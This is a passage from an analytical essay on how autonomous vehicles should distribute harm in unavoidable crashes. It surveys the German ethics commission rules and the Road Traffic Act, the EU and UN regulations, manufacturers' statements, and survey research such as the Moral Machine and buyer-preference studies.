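Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct and whose mistakes they can detect quickly. Mistakes in the rule to swerve and save five are hard to detect quickly, because the rule's overall effect appears only over a very large number of emergencies. By contrast, a rule that makes cars brake too readily annoys passengers every week, so its makers soon hear about it.

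Writing soon after the Tempe crash, Frischmann and Selinger argue instead, in *How Self-Driving Car Policy Will Determine Life, Death and Everything In-Between*, that society has to address such questions while engineers are designing and testing the systems, because otherwise "values become entrenched". They accept that postponing the matter is more reasonable if trolley cases are the only concern. But engineers also have to decide how to distribute lesser injuries, damage and delay, and these decisions become social patterns when they are repeated every day. For example, a traffic system might let someone late for a business meeting through ahead of a parent on the way to a child's recital, or sell priority to whoever pays most.

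They give no example of a maker that tried to change such a setting and failed, so how quickly values become hard to change is unknown. Their argument also supports public discussion more than it supports a fixed rule for crashes. A government could decide who may choose the weights and what makers must disclose, long before anyone knows what the weights should be.

The obvious reply to both arguments is that makers can update software. Nine months after the Tempe crash, Uber had removed the delay and programmed its cars to brake hard even if they could only reduce the severity of a crash. It had also changed the software to keep track of where an object had been and to allow for people crossing mid-road. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car recognised the woman 88 metres away and braked in time. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing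 at no more than 25 mph, so the delay may still have been necessary at 45 mph. Cruise developed a software fix within about a month of its crash.

Updates make the dilemma less severe than it would be for a dam or a motorway, but these corrections came only after someone had been killed or badly hurt. Uber could have changed its treatment of jaywalkers at any time during the earlier test drives. A company also can't send a new sensor over the internet, and a detector that misses children may need thousands of new pictures before an update can help.

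People's expectations may be harder to change than the code. If a company sells cars that put their occupants first, and later updates them to give everyone equal weight, owners lose protection they thought they had paid for. Some will object, and some may refuse the update. Uber, by contrast, could remove its one-second delay without taking anything away from anyone.

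## What have governments and manufacturers already fixed in advance?

Several governments have written rules for harm scenarios into law, even though a statute is harder to change than a company's software. Germany was the first, and its rules go back to a 2017 report by the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving.

### The German commission's rules

The commission put prevention ahead of any rule about victims. It wanted designers to prevent dilemmas, for example by limiting cars to roads they can handle, improving sensors and brakes, warning people at risk, and making cars drive defensively. Three of its twenty rules deal with accidents that happen anyway.

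Rule 7 puts human life first, so a car must, as far as the technology allows, accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person. The commission also ranked animals above property, because highly developed animals can suffer. If no person is in danger, a car should therefore damage a fence rather than hit a horse.

Rule 8 concerns choices between one human life and another. The commission did not want these choices programmed, partly because it doubted the technology and partly for a legal reason. German law may excuse a driver who kills one person to save several, as it may excuse Welzel's official, but only after a court has reviewed the circumstances. The commission thought it would be hard to turn such a judgment into a general instruction written in advance. It wanted an independent public agency to collect and analyse the lessons of real accidents instead.

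Rule 9 makes four statements:

- Software must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- Nobody may offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not.

The first statement is the easiest to follow, since a planner cannot favour the young if it has no information about age. But it can also prevent a useful correction. In the earlier example, the car's detector misses children more often than adults, and a rule to spare children would have more than halved the child's risk. Rule 9 appears to forbid such a rule, so the designers would have to improve the detector or make the car slow down wherever children are likely to be.

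The second and third statements are hard to reconcile. Suppose five people are ahead of a car that can no longer stop, and one person is to the side. A program that reduces the number of injuries would send the car towards the one person, which looks like the offsetting that the rule prohibits.

The commission accepted the ex ante argument for software designed to minimize the number of victims, yet it classified every killing or serious injury by an autonomous system as wrong "without exception". It left open only cases in which several lives are already under imminent threat, and recommended studying them further.

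These positions could be consistent if the rule depends on who was under threat before the car turned. A car skidding towards three people could then steer to hit only one of them, because all three were already under threat, but it could not steer towards someone standing clear. Kirchmair, however, applies the commission's exception to cases like Kohler's, in which the motorist has people ahead and on both sides. On that reading, everyone the car could still reach is under threat, so the ban on offsetting would hardly ever apply to a car that cannot stop. The commission did not define the threat precisely enough to rule out either reading.

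It also had to explain how a company could sell a machine that will sometimes wrongfully harm people. It compared collision avoidance with airbags. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything it reasonably could to minimise such risks. The comparison works for a car that misreads a scene, but it is less convincing for a car that steers into one person to avoid five, because that car is following its programming rather than malfunctioning.

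### What became law in Germany

In 2021 the German parliament adopted some of these rules and left out others. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), the official text of the Road Traffic Act with amendments up to May 2026, requires any car with an "autonomous driving function" to have an accident-avoidance system. Under section 1e(2) no. 2, the system must:

- (a) aim to avoid and reduce harm;
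- (b) consider the importance of the different legal interests at stake if it cannot avoid harming one of them, with human life as the highest priority; and
- (c) give no further weight to personal characteristics if it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another.

The clause covers vehicles that can drive without a human driver in an area the authorities have approved. Cars whose driver must be ready to take over come under a different section, and its list of technical requirements contains nothing comparable. The government drafted the clause mainly with commercial fleets in mind. In the explanatory notes to its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), it used autonomous shuttle buses as the example and assumed that private citizens would not keep such vehicles for the foreseeable future.

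In the notes, the government also argued for keeping the clause general, because nobody could assess every possible dilemma beforehand and a list of solutions would always have gaps. It preferred an abstract rule that gives programmers a framework and respects the constitutional guarantees of dignity and life.

Parliament did not adopt Rule 9's ban on offsetting, but as Kirchmair points out, it did not require cars to save the larger number either. A car with five people ahead and one to the side could steer towards the one, brake in its lane or choose at random, and the clause does not clearly exclude any of these. A manufacturer might argue that clause (a) favours steering towards the one, because hitting one person does less harm than hitting five. A lawyer for the victim could reply that the constitution forbids that choice.

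A later decree, from June 2022, contains a stricter rule. If a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of people outside it, it must not prioritize its occupants over them. Kirchmair reports that people call this the "Mercedes rule", after a remark by a Mercedes manager.

The example from the discussion of cost functions shows what the German rules exclude. In that example, a car either brakes and hits a pedestrian or swerves and endangers its occupant and a cyclist.

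| Weights | Result | Likely position in German law |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally | Swerve | The statute and decree allow it |
| The occupant counts double | Brake | The decree forbids it, because the pedestrian ranks below the occupant |
| The cyclist counts four times, as an uninvolved third party | Brake | Neither forbids it, because the weight depends on the cyclist's position, not on a personal characteristic |
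| The pedestrian counts 40 per cent less, for stepping out | Brake | The decree seems to forbid it, because the pedestrian again ranks below the occupant |

German law would therefore treat the three braking cars differently, but the authorities can enforce the difference only if they know the weights. The manufacturer must make a binding declaration that its car meets the legal requirements, and the car's keeper must store data about accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves. The thirteen required kinds of data include position, speed, acceleration and the software version, but do not expressly include the planner's scores for the paths it rejected. An investigator who knew the version could still rerun that software in a simulator if the manufacturer had kept it.

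Other provisions determine whose safety counts without mentioning dilemmas. The bill defined the minimal risk condition, which a car must reach when in trouble, as a state that offered the greatest possible safety to "other road users and third parties". The statute now includes the occupants. The car must not carry out an order from the remote supervisor that would endanger people in traffic or bystanders, and must enter the minimal risk condition instead. Under the decree, a car without conventional controls may leave that condition only when the supervisor initiates the exit, which is close to the precaution Koopman recommended after the Cruise crash.

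### Should the law count lives?

Kirchmair thinks the German legislature should have gone further. If the statute contains no rule on numbers, the decision falls to the manufacturer, but he would let private parties decide about life and death only in emergencies such as self-defence. He also argues that a law for software must be more precise than one for people, and may even have to contain numbers. In its notes, the government rejects such precision because it considers any detailed solution incomplete.

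Kirchmair leans towards a rule that saves the larger group. He bases this on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life, and argues that the state interferes with that right whatever it does. If it orders cars to hit the smaller group, it is responsible for those deaths. If it forbids this, it lets the larger group die when the cars could have saved them. Random programming also leads to more deaths in total. Kirchmair concedes that Article 2 probably neither requires nor prohibits harm minimisation, and that only a ruling by the European Court of Human Rights would make this clear.

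Most German legal scholars hold that the state may not add up lives at all, because Article 1(1) of Germany's constitution makes human dignity inviolable. In Austria, Iris Eisenberger argues, also on grounds of dignity, that an algorithm may not contain an instruction to kill the smallest number of people. According to Kirchmair, she was the first to take a position on the matter in Austrian legal writing. Other Austrian lawyers disagree, and Austria's constitution does not guarantee dignity as explicitly as Germany's.

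Kirchmair's main reply is that a car usually compares probabilities of harm rather than certain deaths, unlike an air force shooting down a passenger plane. Suppose one path gives each of five people a 0.2 chance of dying and another gives one person a 0.3 chance. The expected number of deaths is 1.0 on the first path and 0.3 on the second, where most likely nobody dies. Calling it a sacrifice to take the second path would be odd when the law lets people drive past schoolchildren every day at some risk to them.

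Kirchmair supports this with a case about the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow, where the Russian authorities used gas against hostage-takers and also exposed the hostages to it. The European Court did not consider the use of the gas itself a violation of the right to life, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving. However, the authorities were trying to rescue the people they endangered, as Kirchmair admits, whereas steering a car towards a pedestrian is not an attempt to rescue that pedestrian.

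The reply based on probability also stops helping when the smaller group is almost certain to die. Kirchmair suggests that the state's duty might favour the larger group even then, but he has to rely on the ex ante argument that all road users form a community that shares the danger and would choose a rule without knowing which group they will be in. As the town with Program A showed, some people do not share the danger equally.

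His remaining arguments are less persuasive. He suggests that valuing one life as highly as several would, taken to the extreme, lead to human extinction, since one person cannot reproduce alone. But a defender of dignity can agree that five deaths are worse than one and still deny that the state may choose the one who dies. He also points out that the laws of war permit attacks that kill civilians if the number is proportionate to the military advantage. This shows that lawyers sometimes count lives, but few people would want traffic law to resemble the law of war.

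Kirchmair's two proposals may be harder to combine than he allows. Dignity and the right to life primarily limit the state. The constitution therefore applies only indirectly to a manufacturer's rule that kills the smaller group, but the same rule written by parliament would be closer to the hijacked aircraft case. Having the state decide gives the decision more democratic authority, but it also strengthens the legal objection to favouring the larger group.

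### The European Union and the United Nations

European law has adopted some of the German rules in slightly different words. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how fully automated vehicles obtain approval for sale. It remains in force, and its latest consolidated version dates from March 2026. The original version forbids any weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable, and forbids cars to put the lives of people inside ahead of those outside. It has no explicit rule on comparing numbers of people. It does require cars to "minimise risks" to occupants and other road users, which Kirchmair notes might or might not include steering towards a smaller group.

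Under one of its provisions, which has no counterpart in the German clause, the system should take account of how vulnerable road users are when it avoids or softens a collision. This could conflict with the ban on using personal characteristics, because a frail old pedestrian is more vulnerable than a young one. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues suggests a way to respect both, since it uses different injury curves for people inside and outside vehicles but ignores age and gender.

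It is less clear whether the ban covers helmets. A helmet is equipment, not a characteristic like age or sex, so a car that steers towards a helmeted motorcyclist because that rider is more likely to survive might not break the ban. The provision on vulnerability could even encourage that choice. Careful riders would then bear extra risk under a rule probably meant to protect vulnerable people.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. There are two texts because countries belong to two separate agreements with different ways of certifying cars. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) reports that the forum adopted one of them, Global Technical Regulation No.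 26, on 24 June, and that carmakers in Canada, China, the EU, Britain, Japan and the United States support the framework. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December. A United Nations notice (2026) gives member countries six months from late July to object to it.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the drafts rely less on strict tests with a pass mark than on three other things:

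- a safety management system, meaning the company's own procedures for finding and controlling risks;
- a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe; and
- monitoring and reporting once the vehicle is in use.

Reviewing safety cases could affect how vehicles act in harm scenarios even without a rule about victims. An official can ask why a planner gives an occupant a certain weight and what evidence supports it. However, two manufacturers could argue for different weights and both persuade the official, so the choices would be better documented but not necessarily more alike.

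The negotiators also discussed a proposal from an organisation called Sentient Futures to include animals in the definition of a road user. Other experts replied that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether including animals would mean that a car had to respond to insects. They agreed to continue the discussion in July. If animals did become road users, a rule that only required cars to minimise harm to road users would need something like the German Rule 7 to give people priority over animals.

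### Britain, China and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard for overall safety but does not rank potential victims. It requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to make British roads safer as a result.

Such a standard can miss increased danger to one group. In the town of one million people, Program A makes the roads safer overall but more dangerous for pedestrians. The German commission's requirement that licensed systems produce less harm than human drivers has the same weakness if officials apply it only to total harm. Authorities could address this by requiring separate figures for pedestrians, cyclists and occupants, which involves no decision about any single crash.

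In July 2025, China's science ministry issued ethics guidelines for research and development in driving automation, but they do not have the legal force of the German statute.

The United States came closest to addressing harm scenarios in September 2016, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency, published its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. The agency asked manufacturers to consider how their cars resolve conflicts between safety, mobility and legality. Its everyday example, like Lin's, was a blocked lane with a double yellow line. It also acknowledged that a car might be able to protect one person only at another's expense, in which case its programming would strongly affect what happened to each. The agency wanted companies to develop such algorithms openly, with advice from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users.

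The policy asked for a fair process but did not prescribe an answer. A year later the agency replaced it with a shorter document, *A Vision for Safety*, which removed ethics from the subjects for companies' voluntary safety assessments and left it for further discussion. Kirchmair reviewed American law in 2023 and found no federal or state rule on moral dilemmas. Arizona, for example, required a driverless car to reach a minimal risk condition if its system failed, but did not specify whom the car may endanger on the way.

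### What manufacturers have promised

In October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver-assistance and active safety systems at Mercedes, made the remark behind the German "Mercedes rule". He told the magazine *Car and Driver* that if a car could be sure of saving only one person, it should save the one inside. Many newspapers took this to mean that Mercedes would put its customers' lives ahead of pedestrians'.

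Daimler, which then owned Mercedes, soon issued a correction saying that the magazine had misquoted von Hugo, that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives, and that the company had made no decision in favour of occupants. Kirchmair cites the original announcement as an example of what the law must stop. The episode is better evidence of how quickly a carmaker retreats from such a position than of how any Mercedes ever behaved. The timing was also awkward for Daimler, because the German commission had first met on 30 September and the company's board member for integrity and legal affairs was one of the commission's fourteen members.

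According to the magazine, von Hugo argued that a car can protect its own occupants with fair certainty, but that no one can predict what will happen to other people after it swerves to avoid them. On this view, the occupants come first because their safety is easier to predict, not because they matter more.

This could favour customers even with equal weights, as an invented example shows. Leaving the road gives the occupant a 0.5 chance of dying, while staying on it gives a pedestrian a chance between 0.3 and 0.9, with an average of 0.6. A planner that uses the average leaves the road, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. A planner that counts only the risk that is certain uses 0.3, so it stays on the road and hits the pedestrian. Both planners weigh the two lives equally, so an inspector who checked only the weights would miss the difference. A court would have to decide whether the second planner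 "subordinates" the pedestrian under the German decree.

Nuro, an American company that began with small delivery vehicles, could make an easier promise. It explained in its 2018 safety report that a vehicle with nobody inside could put people and occupied vehicles ahead of its own contents. Hardly anyone would object to putting a pedestrian ahead of a load of groceries. The pledge is essentially Rule 7 in a commercial setting, and it relies on the freedom Woollard saw in an empty car. But it does not cover a case where the vehicle must hit one of two pedestrians. Nuro has since begun supplying its software for cars that carry passengers, where the promise about groceries no longer settles whether the vehicle may be sacrificed.

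Robotaxi operators tend to write about preventing crashes. In 2022 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, compared its software with a model of a human driver who is always attentive, measuring how often each would avoid a collision and how serious the remaining collisions would be. Such a test shows a good deal about total harm but little about how it is distributed. Kirchmair observes that manufacturers address some extreme situations but not moral dilemmas, and thinks this will continue unless a law forces them to change, because bad outcomes do not help sell cars. The reaction to von Hugo's remark gives manufacturers another reason to stay silent about these dilemmas.

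### Prohibitions, priorities and choices

Most of these rules settle less than people on either side of the dispute might expect. They fall into three groups:

| Kind of rule | Examples | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | No weighting by personal characteristics; no ranking of people outside the car below its occupants | Which of the remaining options the car should take |
| Priority | People before property; people before animals; people before cargo | What to do when every option endangers a person |
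| Choice between people | A rule to save the larger number, or never to steer towards a bystander | Nothing, in the cases it covers |

The prohibitions are pre-set choices in the broad sense, because they influence who bears the risk. But they don't direct harm at anyone in particular, so they avoid the objection that some people are selected for sacrifice. They also require little of a car's sensors, because the car can ignore a person's age without being able to detect it. People who object to ranking victims can therefore support the prohibitions even while the technology is immature.

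Rules that set priorities are also fairly uncontroversial, though they require better perception, because a car that must put people before property has to tell a person from a plastic bag. Among the rules here, only the commission's rule on animals sets out a detailed order, and that order doesn't affect any human being.

Explicit choices between people are much rarer. The commission's protection of uninvolved parties comes close, because it gives someone on a pavement priority over the people who created the risk, but the German parliament left it out of the accident clause. Neither the German statute nor the European regulation, as adopted, expressly requires or forbids a car to hit one person in order to save five. That leaves manufacturers to decide the case philosophers discuss most often, subject to constitutional law that no court has yet applied to such a car.

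Some choices between people are hidden in technical limits. The German decree normally limits a vehicle carrying standing or unbelted passengers to an acceleration of 2.4 metres per second squared, so that they do not fall. At that rate, a shuttle bus travelling at 30 km/h needs about 14.5 metres to stop, compared with 4.3 metres at 8 metres per second squared. If a child runs out ten metres ahead, the bus can stop in time only by exceeding the limit, which could make passengers fall. The decree allows this depending on the danger to the passengers and to others, but it does not specify how many passengers may fall in order to protect the child.

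## Would the market correct a machine's choices?

The law prohibits a few choices, but manufacturers can otherwise decide whom a car endangers when every option puts somebody at risk. Supporters of learning through use expect customers to limit that power. They think a company whose cars behaved badly would lose sales, and its competitors would learn from the mistake.

### Permissionless innovation

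Thierer and Hagemann (2015; working paper 2014) make the fullest version of this argument in *Removing Roadblocks to Intelligent Vehicles and Driverless Cars*. Their principle, "permissionless innovation", is that people may try out new technologies by default. Under it, governments should step in beforehand only if someone can make a compelling case that an invention seriously and immediately threatens the public. Otherwise they can deal with problems as they appear. The opposite policy, the precautionary principle, requires inventors to prove in advance that their inventions will do no harm.

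The main argument that the market would correct a machine's choices comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that people become safer by trying things and making mistakes. A society that forbids any trial with an uncertain outcome keeps its existing dangers, because it never finds the safer alternative.

Thierer and Hagemann accept that driverless cars raise "thorny ethical questions", but they want people to weigh these against the 33,561 deaths on American roads in 2012, about 92 a day. They cite an estimate by the Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank, that driverless cars would save 1,100 American lives a year if they made up 10% of all cars, and 21,700 if they made up 90%. They also note that Lin, who raised the problem of cost functions that decide who dies, called such cases very rare, if realistic at all. They expect "ongoing experimentation and feedback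 mechanisms" to improve how cars respond in such cases.

This is a strong reply to anyone who would hold back a much safer car until philosophers agree. It is weaker as an account of how the improvement would happen, because Thierer and Hagemann don't explain which mechanisms would change a car's choice of victim. Elsewhere in the article they rely on manufacturers' concern for their reputations, but only when discussing protection against hackers. Owners, makers and pedestrians all want to keep hackers out of cars, but their interests conflict when a car has to endanger either its owner or a pedestrian. A maker might then please its customers most by having the car endanger the pedestrian.

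### From a crash to a lost sale

For customers to correct such a choice, someone first has to notice that the car's design affected who was hurt. People who could refuse to buy or ride in the car must then learn this and care enough to choose another. Finally, the maker has to work out why it is losing sales and change the right part of the software.

Market correction works well for faults that customers experience themselves, such as harsh braking, but few customers would ever experience a harm scenario. Suppose a car meets one every 100 million miles and travels 10,000 miles a year. Its owner would wait 10,000 years on average, while a manufacturer with a million such cars would have about 100 cases a year to study. Almost all the evidence from experience therefore reaches the company first, and customers depend on the company, journalists or investigators to pass it on.

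Customers may learn little from a crash that does become public, because witnesses cannot see the weights in the planner. Companies' announcements are not much more reliable. *All things equal*, a 2025 study of how experts on automated vehicles reason about trolley problems, still reports that Mercedes announced it would put occupants first, although the company disowned that position in 2016. Ordinary buyers can hardly know which cars to avoid if researchers can still get this wrong.

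### What buyers want

Even well-informed customers would correct selective sacrifice only if they objected to it. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which the journal *Science* published in 2016, tested this in six online surveys of 1,928 Americans in total:

| Survey | People | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 76 per cent thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians |
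| 2 | 451 | 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | With a relative in the car, the median likelihood of buying was 50 out of 100 for a car that protects its passengers and 19 for one that minimises deaths |
| 4 | 267 | A car that kills its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points out of 100 for morality, 50 as a car for others and 33 as a car to buy |
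| 5 | 376 | Average support for a law requiring such sacrifices was below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | The median likelihood of buying was 59 without such a law and 21 with it |

Most participants therefore approved of cars that minimise deaths and wanted other people to have them, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their own passengers. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone is tempted to benefit from other people's restraint without showing any themselves. A law could remove the temptation but, judging by the last survey, it might also put people off buying driverless cars. The delay in adopting them could then cause more deaths than the law prevented.

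The surveys are weaker evidence about future sales. Participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and earned 25 cents each for answering hypothetical questions. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the gap between 59 and 21 reflected opinion at the start of a public debate and might not last. Thierer and Hagemann would expect it to shrink, because people resisted telephones and cameras at first and later came to depend on them.

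The preference for self-protection also depends on who is in the car. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) reports that participants who imagined themselves alone in the car slightly preferred to buy the one that minimises deaths. Average car occupancy is well below 1.5, so most cars carry only their driver. But a parent who occasionally takes a child to school might choose a car with the child in mind.

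Newer evidence suggests that buyers may give little weight to whom a car protects. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, asked 1,032 Koreans to choose between cars that differed in whether they protected the driver or pedestrians, who was responsible for accidents, the yearly chance of an accident, how far the owner could personalise the algorithm, and price. Whether a car protected the driver or pedestrians had no significant effect on how much respondents valued it. They strongly preferred cars with fewer accidents, and cars whose manufacturer or software developer, rather than the driver, took responsibility.

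The Korean experiment resembles shopping more closely than the American surveys do, because people had to weigh ethics against price and safety. But an average effect can be near zero because buyers want opposite things. Men, city dwellers and people with lower incomes were more likely to prefer cars that protect the driver.

If the Korean result holds elsewhere, Schuster's forecast that cars programmed to minimise harm would sell badly is too pessimistic. A maker could give everyone equal weight or favour the car's occupants, and lose few customers either way. Buyers would press makers hard to reduce accidents, as Thierer and Hagemann hope, while leaving them free to decide who suffers in the accidents that remain.

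### What the Moral Machine measured

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) covered a much wider range of victims. It used an online game to collect 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Each session showed 13 accidents in which a car could stay on course or swerve, and the player chose who would die. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

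The researchers then estimated how much each factor changed a character's chance of survival. Players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones, averaged over the other factors. They most strongly preferred to spare people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They only slightly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers.

Of the three groups of countries, an Eastern group that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia had a weaker preference for sparing the young, and a Southern group made up largely of Latin American countries had a stronger one. The Southern group also strongly preferred to spare women and people who looked fit. Players in richer countries with stronger institutions were harsher towards jaywalkers. A manufacturer that wanted to follow public opinion would therefore have to program its cars differently in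 different places, or ignore some customers' preferences.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the players chose to take part and may not represent their countries. The game also specified who everyone was and who would die, which no real car could determine with certainty.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, made the more fundamental criticism that the game forced players to choose between groups and never let them ask for equal treatment. They offered that option to only some of the 2,352 people they studied in the United States and Britain. Among those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, but 97.9 per cent of those who could ask the car to treat both equally did so. In a further study, 89.9 per cent of 993 people preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, over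 one that also considered age, sex and status.

In their reply, Awad and colleagues objected to the wording. The first two options in the main study mentioned killing, while the third was only to "treat the lives" of both groups equally. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but most people still chose it on nearly all of them.

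Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 players who had set a slider for each factor, with the middle position meaning equality. These answers still showed strong preferences for saving more lives, the young, law-abiding pedestrians, and people over pets. For sex, fitness and social status, the most common answer was equality. Each slider started near the preference implied by the player's earlier choices, which may have influenced the answers, but the pattern was similar among players who had moved the slider.

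Both methods therefore indicate that people want cars to save more lives and to ignore sex, fitness and status. The methods conflict on age, where people's answers depend on how researchers ask the question. In a small laboratory study from 2025, *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles in the moral machine*, 34 participants again favoured larger groups over smaller ones and people over pets. Participants also found a car's decision more acceptable when it matched their own, which suggests that no single rule would satisfy every customer.

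*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to using such survey answers to test whether a car behaves rightly, because that treats them as a stand-in for moral facts. Averaging the answers causes a further problem. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines a proposal to estimate each player's preferences, combine them into one set of weights, and have the car pick the option with the highest score. If 60 per cent of people wanted to spare pedestrians and 40 per cent wanted just as strongly to spare passengers, a car using the average would spare the pedestrians every time, and the minority would never get its way. A market could do better because the 40 per cent could buy a different car, but pedestrians would then bear the consequences.

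### When every buyer protects themselves

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that such purchases could make even the buyers less safe. According to Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, they describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by being selfish whatever the others do, but if everyone is selfish, all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

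In *Autonomous cars*, Pan (2022) summarises their example, in which one car carries one person, another carries two, and each of the three is equally likely to be in any seat. To complete the example, we can assume that the cars are about to collide and that each car is equally likely to be the one that determines which car's occupants die. Each person has set their car either to minimise deaths or to protect its occupants.

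The car with two people always saves them, because that both protects its occupants and minimises deaths. The setting matters only when the person travelling alone has to decide. One of the three, whom Gogoll and Müller call Johanna, then has these chances of dying:

| | The others minimise deaths | The others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises deaths | 1 in 3 | 2 in 3 |
| Johanna protects herself | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2 |

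Johanna lowers her risk by one sixth if she protects herself, whatever the others choose. The others can reason the same way, and if everyone does, each person's risk rises from one in three to one in two, and the expected number of deaths rises from 1 to 1.5. Gogoll and Müller conclude that governments should require every car to minimise harm to everyone affected.

The example depends heavily on the unequal numbers. If each car carried one person, one of the two would die under either setting, so selfish settings would cause no additional deaths. Since most cars carry only a driver, the losses in real traffic would come mainly from unequal risks, as when a car avoids a small danger to its occupant by creating a large one for somebody else. The table also gives Johanna's chances only once a harm scenario has occurred. If that happens once in 10,000 years of driving, few buyers will pay much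 to improve their odds, which fits the Korean results.

Gogoll and Müller also assume that everyone is equally likely to sit in either car. Someone who only walks faces no dilemma, because selfish settings put them in more danger without benefiting them.

### Letting the passenger choose

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose letting the passenger decide. The simplest version of their knob has an altruistic setting that favours people outside the car, an egoistic one that favours passengers, and an impartial one between them. If the passengers are in no danger, the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths.

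A more precise version gives the passenger's life a weight between zero and one, and the other person's life the remainder. Suppose swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger and driving on has a 0.9 chance of killing a pedestrian. If the passenger's weight is 0.6, swerving has a weighted risk of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and driving on has one of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk of death were only 0.7, the weighted risk of driving on would be 0.28, and the car would drive on. With equal weights, it would still swerve.

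Contissa and colleagues have a legal reason for preferring the knob. The state of necessity, a legal defence that may excuse a driver who kills to survive, may not cover a programmer. They think the defence might cover a passenger who chose the egoistic setting beforehand, because the passenger's own life is at stake.

But if the law excuses drivers because of the pressure of the moment, as Wörner holds for German law, a passenger who set the knob in advance has no better claim to that excuse than the programmer. The German decree and the European regulation also forbid putting occupants' lives first in the vehicles they cover, so the egoistic setting would be unlawful in those vehicles.

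The knob could also let passengers be extremely selfish. A passenger with a weight of 0.95 would have the car drive into a pedestrian, who would certainly die, rather than accept a 10 per cent risk of dying. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law should allow this. They want each legal system to set a limit, and they would hold both the maker and the passenger liable if the knob allowed an illegal choice.

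Someone other than the passenger must therefore still decide how far the knob can turn. The maker also has to choose a default setting, which many people would probably never change, and decide what "impartial" means, because rules that count everyone equally can disagree. In an example from Contissa and colleagues, one pedestrian has a 0.9 chance of dying if the car drives on, and three passers-by each have a 0.6 chance of dying if it swerves. A car that minimises expected deaths would drive on, because that gives 0.9 expected deaths instead of 1.8, while a car that follows the philosopher Derek Leben's rule of protecting whoever faces the greatest risk would swerve.

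Bracanović's main objection is that nobody on the pavement has consented to die so that a passenger can live. People use one another as means all the time, but with consent, as when a customer relies on a driver to deliver a pizza. Bracanović also rejects a compulsory setting, partly for the same reasons as the German commission. He proposes instead a car with no rule for choosing between lives, although the planner's ordinary cost function would then determine the outcome.

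The knob would give some customers a choice they want. *Analysis of autonomous vehicle buyer's decisions* reports that passengers preferred to make such choices themselves, and that having a choice raised their trust and willingness to buy. Asia Business Daily's *Can We Trust AI Decisions in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2025), apparently describing the same research, reports that 48 people in virtual reality had five seconds to decide what to do when a sinkhole appeared. Deciding in five seconds is different from setting a knob weeks earlier. Also, nobody asked people outside the car whether the passenger's choice made them trust the car more.

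### People who are not customers

Pedestrians cannot change how a car is programmed by refusing to buy it, because it can put them at risk without their consent. They can complain, sue or vote, but their preferences affect sales only if buyers share them.

Heavy vehicles show how buyers can make themselves safer by putting other people in more danger. If two 1,500-kilogram cars collide head-on at 50 km/h each, both undergo a change in speed of about 50 km/h. If one car is 1,000 pounds (454 kilograms) heavier, its change in speed falls to about 43 km/h and the other's rises to about 57 km/h. The extra weight protects the heavier car's occupants partly by making the crash worse for everyone in the lighter one.

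In *Pounds That Kill* (2014), the economists Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer used American crash records to measure the effect. They compared vehicles of the same weight and found that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised the risk of death by 40 to 50 per cent. They estimated that covering the harm heavy vehicles do to others would require a petrol tax of about a dollar a gallon.

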